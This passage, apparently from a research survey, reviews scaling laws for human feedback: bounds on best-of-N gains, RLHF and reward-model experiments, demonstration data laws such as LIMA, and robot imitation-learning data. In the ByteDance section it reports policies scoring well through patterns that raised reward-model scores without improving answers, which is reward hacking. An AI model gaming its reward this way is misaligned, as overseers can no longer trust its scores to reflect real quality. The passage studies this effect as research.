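The square root and the logarithm come from how the largest of many Gaussian draws behaves. The chance that one draw lies more than z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Among k draws, about one will be that high when k e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 log k). The largest of k draws therefore lies about σ√(2 log k) above the mean. This rule slightly overestimates the distance at small k. The true averages are 1.5σ for 10 draws, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in k adds less than the one before.

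The proof replaces the rough count with an inequality. For any t > 0, the expected largest gain among k draws is at most

(log k) / t + t σ² / 2

and setting t = √(2 log k) / σ makes this exactly σ√(2 log k).

The number of answers covered by the comparisons limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about the other answers, so each has an expected value of μ. Even if the comparisons identified the best relevant answer without error, the gain could not exceed the gain from picking the best of 2pM draws. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

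The divergence budget sets the other limit. If the starting policy gives each of N answers with equal probability and the trained policy always gives the best one, the KL divergence between them is log N. A budget of K therefore allows a choice among e^K answers, the best of which scores about σ√(2K) above the mean. The smaller of the two limits caps the improvement.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller K prevents the policy from making full use of the comparisons, while a larger K lets it move towards answers that the comparisons provide no information about, which risks over-optimisation. Suppose p is 0.01 and a team has 10,000 comparisons. About 200 of the compared answers are relevant to a prompt, so K should be about 5.3, and the gain is at most 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, K should be about 7.6, and the limit rises by about 20%, to 3.9σ.

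A team can't look up p for a real dataset, because p is a stylised measure of how much comparisons for one prompt help with another. But multiplying M by ten adds about 2.3 to log(pM) for any p, as long as pM is large. The advice is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing a first budget.

Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to the upper limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks those answers completely. Picking the highest-ranked relevant answer, within the budget, gains about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are large. Because log √M is half of log M, the upper limit is at most about √2 times this gain for large M. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking the answers by how often they win makes the gain grow at the same rate, though it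 may take more comparisons before this growth appears.

### Testing the formula on 300,000 comparisons

The experiments also use a model instead of people to judge answers. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public website where people compare chatbots and sampled 600 answers to each from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, and a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair, giving 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

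For the test, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The proxy chose the best of N answers, with N up to 8,192, and the gold model scored the choice. For each M, they recorded the highest average gain over all values of N. Scoring every answer takes more than a million judgements. If people made these judgements at $1.30 each, the estimated price of a human comparison, the test would cost about $1.4 million and the training labels another $390,000.

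They also tried an idealised version of reinforcement learning that keeps the same 8,192 answers but gives more weight to those with higher proxy scores. In some runs they made the labels noisy by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They fitted each set of ten results with a constant plus a multiple of √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gain that a formula explains, for four of the ten settings.

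| Proxy size | Labels from the gold model | How answers were selected | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

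The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. With exact labels, statistical tests support √log M over log M for the two larger proxies but show no difference for the smallest one. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. The abstract's R² range of 97% to 99% covers only the exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human data, R² is between about 95% and 96%.

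The fitted curve is very flat. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. Half of the gain over that range arrives by about 10,000 comparisons, whatever the fitted constants are. Another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total, or 150 million if the gain is proportional to log M instead.

These results show the best that a team could do with each proxy, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to pick the best N on the same prompts for which they report results. A team without a gold model would have to estimate the best N from a limited number of human judgements, and would lose part of the gain if it chose wrong. Aouad and colleagues also fitted only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so only the theory supports the advice to let K grow like log(pM).

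The formula describes the proxies' improvement well, as the R² values show, but the argument about independent draws does not explain it. That argument assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any other answers. If each answer also appeared in only one pair, as in the experiment, the only information about an answer would be whether it had won or lost. Picking a winner gains 0.56σ on average, however many pairs there are, so the curve would level off almost at once. In the experiment, the proxies kept improving because they learned features of good answers that carried over to new prompts.

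How the dataset grew may have affected the slope. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt at every dataset size, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Six hundred comparisons spread over 600 prompts would probably have trained a better proxy than 600 from two prompts. A team that starts with varied prompts might therefore begin higher on the curve and gain less from adding data. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

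### Training captures less than selection does

Earlier work suggests that policy training benefits less from a good reward model than best-of-N does. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, focusing mainly on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Their reward-model data included both preferences and labels for whether an answer was correct.

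Choosing the best of N answers with the reward model brought large improvements on four reasoning benchmarks, but training the policy with N answers per prompt brought much smaller ones. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. Training with four answers per prompt raised this to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With sixteen answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6. If the same gap exists for human preferences, the curve that Aouad and colleagues measured overstates the improvement a team would get from training its policy.

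Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had compared only two policies, but the one with 6 billion parameters likewise gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, even though both peaked at nearly the same divergence. A law fitted on a small policy may therefore overestimate the gains for a large one.

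Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for training the policy. Scores on mathematics and code rose quickly and then flattened, while the reward kept climbing. More data for the reward model, by contrast, continued to help. In one experiment they used 11,000 mathematics questions and increased the solutions per question from 5 to 40. In another they kept 40 solutions per question and went from an eighth of the questions to all of them. Both changes improved best-of-N performance, but for the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question.

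Mathematical solutions are right or wrong, so that experiment is weak evidence about matters of taste. On AlignBench, a general chat test from which Hou and colleagues removed the reasoning questions, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. They suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in people's preferences.

### More prompts with the same reward model

Adding prompts for policy training requires no new human labels, because the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (a different team from Shen, Sharma and Qin) added 5 million prompts to an original set of 1 million. The extra prompts did not improve the policy, whose test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

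The reward model scored many of the policy's answers too highly. It compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several answers from the starting policy. It rated the policy's answer above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

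Shen and colleagues at ByteDance then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, about 500,000. When they added these to the original million, test scores kept rising between steps 2,000 and 4,000, where the baseline had flattened. Keeping the lowest 20% or 50% gave worse results. On a larger model of about 150 billion parameters, the selected prompts raised the overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1.

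How long training kept helping depended on where the reward came from. On tasks that a program could check, for example by running the code, scores improved throughout. When the reward model compared answers with a known solution, scores improved until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, or one that compared answers with a reference from the starting policy, they improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. Extra prompts train the policy further to score well on the same reward model, including where that model is wrong. They cannot replace human comparisons that would correct those mistakes, and the ByteDance results do not show how much such comparisons would help.

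### A test with architects

Direct evidence from people is rare. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained small language models at Autodesk to lay out floors of apartment buildings, using feedback from practising architects. The architects rated and ranked four model-generated floor plans for each building outline, then corrected the best one. The corrections provided about 10,000 demonstrations, and the rankings provided about 90,000 comparisons.

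Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning with the first 1,500 examples of feedback, then the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. Performance generally rose, but they conclude that gains diminish as feedback accumulates. They suggest tracking performance during collection to decide when to stop. On synthetic buildings, performance leveled off early. On real building outlines, however, two of the largest gains came at 3,000 examples and at 9,000, the last step, so those results give little reason to stop there.

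The experiment could not isolate the effect of the amount of feedback. The architects worked in rounds, and the team retrained the plan-generating model between rounds, so later examples came from a better model, as Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues point out. The jump at 9,000 might reflect better plans to rank and correct, or just a larger number of plans. A team could separate the two by drawing random subsets of different sizes from the finished collection, so that each contained the same mix of early and late examples.

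Human feedback also supplied only part of the training signal. Reinforcement learning rewarded the policy for following rules, such as keeping rooms inside the building and not letting them overlap. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's first attempt at a plan for a real outline passed every check 24% of the time before post-training and 37% after fine-tuning on the architects' corrections. Reinforcement learning with the rules alone raised the pass rate to 75%, and adding the reward model raised it to 79%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 77% with or without the reward model.

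Those checks show whether a plan is valid, but architects also care about qualities that no rule covers. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues used an AI model that can read images to compare plans from policies trained with and without the reward model. For the smallest policy they tested, with 410 million parameters, it more often chose the plans from the version trained on rules alone. As policy size increased, it increasingly chose plans from the version trained with the reward model. Its choices had matched the architects' on 77.5% of 10,000 pairs, so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide to what architects prefer. Ten human labellers later chose the finished 0.6-billion-parameter model's plans over those of five general-purpose models in 89.3% of their votes. The labellers did not compare the versions trained on 1,500 and 9,000 examples, which would have shown directly how much the additional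 feedback improved the plans by human judgment.

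## How does performance grow with the number of written demonstrations?

Teams usually start with demonstrations because comparisons are useful only once a model can write answers worth comparing. A model's loss on held-out examples tends to fall as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the curve can be nearly flat at first, and its slope differs between tasks. Lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. By some measures, a model trained on 1,000 careful examples gains little from more, but by others it keeps improving up to the largest sets researchers have tried.

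### What pretraining is worth in examples

A pretrained model needs fewer examples than an untrained one. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the difference in units of data. They trained language models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted it with

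D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on English text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In their example, a model with 40 million parameters saw 300,000 characters of Python. Its loss matched that of an untrained model given roughly 1,000 times as much. (The fitted formula gives a multiple closer to 500.)

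Because α is small, this advantage shrinks quickly as the fine-tuning set grows. Ten times more Python multiplies D_T by only 10^0.18, or 1.5, while ten times more parameters multiplies it by 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that making a model ten times larger helps about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data. When they pretrained on a mix of English and other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. The model then started with better performance, and each additional character of Python helped it less.

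The formula holds only when Python data is scarce. When it was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made their weights hard to change. The experiments also used code from public repositories, not answers people wrote to prompts. Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether the formula holds for supervised training.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives a formula for the loss itself, fitted to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

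L(p, f) = (A p^(−α) + G) f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the floor. More pretraining shrinks the term in brackets, but never below G, the "transfer gap". If G is above zero, even unlimited pretraining leaves some error that only fine-tuning examples can remove.

### Why the curve can start flat

Those experiments began with fairly large fine-tuning sets. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, looked at smaller ones. They fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The training sets ran from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, doubling each time. Loss fell slowly at first and then settled into a power law. To describe both parts, they proposed

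L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of examples and D_l, the "pre-learned data size", stands for what the model already knows about the task. D_l is added to D^β and not to D, so it is not itself a number of examples. Fine-tuning contributes as much as pretraining when D reaches D_l^(1/β).

The flat start follows from the formula. On logarithmic scales, the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls with a slope of

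β × D^β / (D_l + D^β)

The slope is close to zero when D is small, because D_l dominates the denominator, and it approaches β as D grows and D_l matters less. The table uses invented values of β = 0.5, D_l = 100, B = 200 and E = 1.

| Examples | Loss | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 0.38 |
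| 1,000,000 | 1.18 | 0.45 |

A team that runs pilots with 100 and 1,000 examples and fits an ordinary power law would predict a loss of 2.06 at 100,000 examples, even if it used the correct floor. The true value is 1.48, so the team might cancel data collection that was worth doing.

An ordinary power law with a floor cannot follow this shape, because Lin and colleagues proved that its slope on logarithmic scales can only become shallower as data grow. Their own formula also has four adjustable numbers, but its average fitting error across their models and tasks was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older one. The better fit doesn't prove that prior knowledge causes the flat start, but it shows that small pilots can mislead. Two of the win-rate curves that Banerjee and colleagues measured on summaries had a similar flat start.

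### Whether to buy examples or a larger model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, combined model size and number of examples in one formula:

L(N, D) = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

They fitted it to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and kept a 16-billion-parameter model to check the predictions. The training examples came from existing collections of translations and news summaries. The table gives the exponents for full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. The last column is 2^(α/β), the factor by which the number of examples must grow to lower the loss as much as doubling the model's size does.

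| Task | Examples used | α (model size) | β (examples) | One doubling of model size equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times the examples |
| English to Chinese | 1 million to 25 million | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times the examples |
| Summaries in four languages | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times the examples |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that model size matters more than the amount of pretraining text. Their exponents show that it also matters more than the number of examples. With full fine-tuning, ten times as many examples cut the removable error by 18% to 29%. With LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, they cut it by only 6% to 17%.

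Because the two terms multiply, a given increase in examples cuts the removable error by the same fraction at every model size. Larger models have less error left, so their absolute gain is smaller. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the terms, which would make the absolute gain the same at every size. Multiplying them predicted the held-out results slightly better on average, though not in every setting.

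These exponents may not hold for a team with 5,000 demonstrations, because nearly all the full fine-tuning runs used at least 100,000 examples, far beyond the flat region that Lin and colleagues found in many of their curves. The predictions for the 16-billion-parameter model were also far off in some cases, particularly for LoRA on English-to-Chinese translation. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the small number of model sizes and an unstable pretraining run. They also warn that creative tasks may behave differently from translation and summarisation.

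### Demonstrations of web browsing

Pretraining had not taught GPT-3 the commands of the text-based browser that WebGPT uses to search the web, so Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to research and write answers. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the trained policy's reward-model score by about 0.13. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gain means a predicted 53% preference for the new policy over the old one. Doubling the policy's parameters raised the score by about 0.09, although that trend was noisier. Extra demonstrations therefore helped at least as much as extra parameters, unlike in the translation experiments.

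Human comparisons helped more. When the reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 answers from the largest policy, people preferred the result to that policy's ordinary answers 68% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.75 on the same scale. At 0.13 per doubling, matching that with demonstrations alone would take almost six more doublings, to about 330,000 demonstrations. This estimate is rough because it compares people's choices with a model's scores.

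It is also probably too low, because a policy that copies people perfectly would be preferred to them only half the time. Nakano and colleagues note that such a policy might do slightly better by making fewer random errors, but they did not expect demonstrations alone to improve it much further. Their best model, which also used the comparisons, beat the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

### The case for 1,000 examples

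In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that most chat models needed far fewer demonstrations than developers were collecting. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

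On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples that a language model generated for the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

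They then tested the effect of quantity by training a 7-billion-parameter model on larger and larger sets of filtered answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades stayed level while the training set grew 16-fold. By contrast, filtering the training answers for quality and style, with their number fixed at 2,000, raised the average grade by half a point.

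This experiment added only more examples of the same kind, so 16 times as many examples from new sources might still have helped. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat grades to a lack of variety in the prompts. LIMA also did not match GPT-4, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and rated LIMA's equal or better in the other 43%. LIMA was less robust than commercial models, too. It responded unsafely to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, after training on only 13 examples of how to handle such requests.

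### Accuracy that keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion by testing tasks with more objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. They fitted accuracy, as a percentage, with

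P = a × D^(1/b)

The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. People wrote the mathematics problems and the Dolly instructions, while language models generated the coding and Conifer examples. The last two columns follow from the fitted values of a and b.

| Task | Largest training set | Accuracy multiplied by, for 10 times the examples | Examples at which the formula reaches 100% |
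|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 | 1.35 | 280,000 |
| Questions with several steps | 2,700 | 1.35 | 19 million |
| Coding | 10,000 | 1.10 | 19 trillion |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 1.21 | 1.1 million |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 15,000 | 1.12 | 58 billion |

Accuracy followed the formula more regularly on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions than on instruction following. Coding accuracy grew regularly but slowly, by only about 10% for ten times the examples. The two instruction sets, Conifer and Dolly, led to different slopes on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints such as a required format. Conifer's prompts contain such constraints and Dolly's mostly don't, so each Conifer example probably taught the model more of what IFEval measures.

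Like the straight line fitted to reward-model accuracy, this power law eventually predicts accuracy above 100%, so it must fail with enough examples. For the larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, the curve fitted to mathematics gives 86% at 7,500 examples, 93% at 15,000, 100% at about 30,000 and 108% at 60,000. Each doubling adds more percentage points than the one before, whereas a power law for error has diminishing returns. The formula also predicts zero accuracy without fine-tuning, although a base model can usually answer some questions correctly.

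The forecast is very different if the formula is fitted to error instead of accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve gives 48% accuracy at 1,000 mathematics examples and 62% at 7,500, so error falls from 52% to 38%. Assuming an error floor of zero, this drop corresponds to an exponent of 0.16. At 280,000 examples, the error formula predicts 79% accuracy, while the accuracy formula predicts 100%. An error floor above zero would lower the 79% forecast further.

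### How the metric decides the answer

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the test task. They scored both models for accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose the better answer using the instructions Zhou and colleagues gave their judges.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA version | GPT-4o preferred task version |
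|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions with several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o almost always preferred the answers of the model that was right a third as often as the other, apparently because they read more like a chatbot's. Anyone who looked only at the win rate would have concluded that LIMA's examples were enough. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, so win rates are not always misleading.

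The models' mistakes support the same explanation. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets. A metric that depends mainly on style will therefore level off early, unlike one that requires a correct answer.

The metric cannot explain the whole difference, because the teams also added different kinds of data. Raghavendra and colleagues added examples that closely resembled their tests, whereas Zhou and colleagues added forum answers and tested on general requests. Neither team trained models on growing sets of general, varied demonstrations and scored those same models on both helpfulness and accuracy.

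Another part of the hypothesis is that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3's training data ended. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 37% of questions that required it to combine an event with another fact. A version that had first learned multi-step reasoning from demonstrations answered 55%. The reasoning demonstrations contained no information about the events, so they had taught the model to use new facts better.

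Later work has mostly kept a narrower version of the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes research that traces much of the change from fine-tuning to a small group of stylistic tokens, which a short prompt or a few well-chosen examples can shift, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. The 1,000-example result is therefore a reasonable guide for budgeting demonstrations to teach tone and format, but a poor one for teaching a skill the model lacks.

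### Tripling the data in 2026

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured how much extra examples help on more recent models and commercial tasks. They work at Baseten, which sells services for running and training models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples, each seen once. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task.

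The percentages were almost the same at all three model sizes. Zhang and colleagues' fitted formula predicts this when the floor is low, because model size and number of examples are separate factors in it. A team could therefore estimate the percentage gain on a small model and expect a similar gain on a somewhat larger one, but it could not use an estimate from another task.

The difference between 20% and 8% has a large effect on cost. Under a pure power law with no floor, a cut of 20% from tripling the data means that 3^(−b) = 0.80, so b is 0.20. For the security task, 3^(−b) = 0.92 and b is 0.076. To cut the loss on the security task by 20% as well, a team would need

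0.80^(−1/0.076) ≈ 19 times the data

or about 95,000 examples in place of 5,000. On the leasing task, 15,000 are enough. To halve the loss, the leasing task would need about 30 times the data and the security task about 9,000 times.

If the loss has a floor that more data cannot lower, improving on the security task would take even more examples. If half of the loss at 5,000 examples were irreducible, cutting the loss by 20% would take 25 times the data, based on the same measurements. If more than 80% were irreducible, no number of examples would achieve that cut. Three dataset sizes are too few to locate the floor, and O'Neill and colleagues do not claim to have fitted a full scaling law for data.

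A model, rather than people, wrote these demonstrations. It drafted each answer, an evaluator graded the draft and explained any failure, and the model revised it until it passed. The answers are therefore unusually consistent, which makes small changes in loss easier to see. Human writers disagree about what a good answer looks like, so the loss on their demonstrations would probably have a higher floor. Their demonstrations might also cover more varied approaches, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the slope would be steeper or shallower.

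### Why repeating examples is not enough

New examples lowered the loss more than repeating old ones in experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, though repetition requires no extra writing. The researchers held the total number of examples seen equal, so a model might see 5,000 examples twice or 10,000 once. Using 10,000 distinct examples instead of making more passes over 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. The best number of passes barely changed with more data, staying at about two.

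With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks by the eighth pass. Yet answer quality, as graded by GPT-5.5, stayed the same or improved. Zhou and colleagues also found in 2023 that LIMA's answers improved while its loss on held-out examples got worse, and they chose when to stop training by inspecting answers to 50 development prompts.

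When O'Neill and colleagues changed only the learning rate and batch size, models with lower loss tended to give better answers. This relationship did not hold between model families, and Llama models could have lower loss than Qwen models but worse grades. A law fitted to loss can therefore help a team compare dataset sizes under a fixed training procedure, but a team with a target for answer quality needs to measure answer quality directly.

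Extra passes also damaged other abilities. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one customer-support task lowered its IFEval score from 0.78 to 0.73 after two passes and to 0.34 after eight. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three. A curve that tracks only the trained task would not show these losses.

### Examples, tokens or kinds of instruction

Hernandez and colleagues counted characters, while most of the other experiments above counted examples. Examples vary greatly in length. In LIMA's training set, the how-to answers averaged 1,811 tokens and those from the existing set of language tasks averaged 92. LIMA's 1,000 examples totaled about 750,000 tokens.

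Within one dataset, the unit hardly matters. If each example has t tokens on average, then n examples contain T = tn tokens, and

E + A n^(−b) = E + (A t^b) T^(−b)

The exponent stays the same and only the constant in front changes. A team could fit the law to the number of examples and convert the answer to tokens, if later examples are about as long as the early ones.

Answer length can matter a lot when comparing datasets. In the four commercial tasks that O'Neill and colleagues studied, the average answer was about 20 times longer in one than in another. Differences in the total number of training tokens accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss, and the tasks with more tokens had higher loss. Four tasks are too few to show that longer answers harm training, because length could reflect difficulty or some other difference between the tasks. Longer answers do raise labour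 costs, because a person takes longer to write 1,800 tokens than 90. A price per example is therefore informative only for examples of similar length.

The scaling exponent can depend on whether we count examples or kinds of instruction. As a simple model, suppose that n examples cover K kinds of instruction, that K grows like n^c, and that removable error falls like K^(−g). That error then falls like n^(−cg). If every new example introduces a new kind, c is 1 and the exponent is g. If new examples mostly repeat old kinds, c is close to zero and the curve looks flat, even though a few examples of a new kind could still help a lot.

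LIMA's results fit this description. With 2,000 examples from each source, training on varied Stack Exchange questions produced better answers than training on how-to articles, although Zhou and colleagues note that the sources differ in other ways too. The original 1,000 examples were all single-turn. In ten test conversations, 45% of the model's replies were excellent and 15 out of 42 failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, a 3% increase in the number of examples, and retrained the model, 76% were excellent and 1 out of 46 failed.

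## What changes when people demonstrate physical tasks or games?

For robots, the number of different rooms and objects in the demonstrations usually matters more than the number of demonstrations. Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a person operates a robot or plays a game and a policy learns to predict each recorded action from roughly what the person could see at that moment, such as a camera image.

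### Counting rooms and objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) draws on more than 40,000 human demonstrations and over 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could work in many buildings without moving a robot. About 90% of the recordings were usable.

The researchers studied two tasks in detail. In the pouring task, the robot grasps a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. In the mouse task, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad. For each task, they collected one dataset with 32 objects in a single environment, one with a single object in 32 environments, and one with a different object in each of 32 environments. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object or environment.

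They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects, environments or environment–object pairs, and on different fractions of the demonstrations. They tested each policy on eight new objects or in eight new environments. A tester gave 0 to 3 points for each step of the task without knowing which policy was running, and the score is the share of the maximum points. Policies trained on one pair scored 0.05 on pouring and 0.13 on the mouse task, while those trained on 32 pairs scored 0.88 and 0.92.

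The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = A X^(−b)

where X is the number of objects, environments or pairs. The exponents in the table follow from the published test scores.

| What increased | Exponent b, pouring | Exponent b, mouse | Increase needed to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.3 times (pouring), 4.4 times (mouse) |
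| Environment–object pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 | 3.3 times (pouring), 2.8 times (mouse) |

In these experiments, more environments also meant more demonstrations, but the gain remains when the number of demonstrations is fixed. The next table compares policies that all learned from about 450 demonstrations.

| Environment–object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
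| 4 | about 113 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Adding demonstrations with the same environments and objects helped only up to a point. With 16 environments and four objects in each, going from 64 to 800 demonstrations raised the pouring score from 0.48 to 0.78 and the mouse score from 0.29 to 0.66. With 6,400 demonstrations, the scores were slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.63. When each environment had one object, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs.

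### Why extra demonstrations stop helping

Two demonstrations in the same kitchen share the lighting, the table and the background. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot recordings are so highly correlated that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. A standard formula from survey sampling shows the effect. Suppose that each of M environments supplies K demonstrations, and that any two demonstrations from the same environment have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth

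MK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent demonstrations. With an invented ρ of 0.1, 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments are worth 271 independent ones. Raising K to 120 brings this to only 298, and it can never pass 320. If the team instead spent the same effort on 77 environments with 50 demonstrations each, they would be worth 652. A policy does much more than estimate an average, so the formula only illustrates why the curve flattens.

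The number of demonstrations can matter more when a task demands precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate on three tasks, including inserting a peg, fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. A second formula linked the number needed to the required precision. Scripts and a trained agent supplied those demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence of how many human demonstrations a team would need. In the pouring experiment, the researchers also expect that more dexterous tasks may take more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

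### Planning a collection from the law

Based on these results, the researchers recommended collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one new object in each and 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. They judged that 32 pairs would generally be enough. They tested this plan on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of towel trials and 90% of charger trials, close to the 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task.

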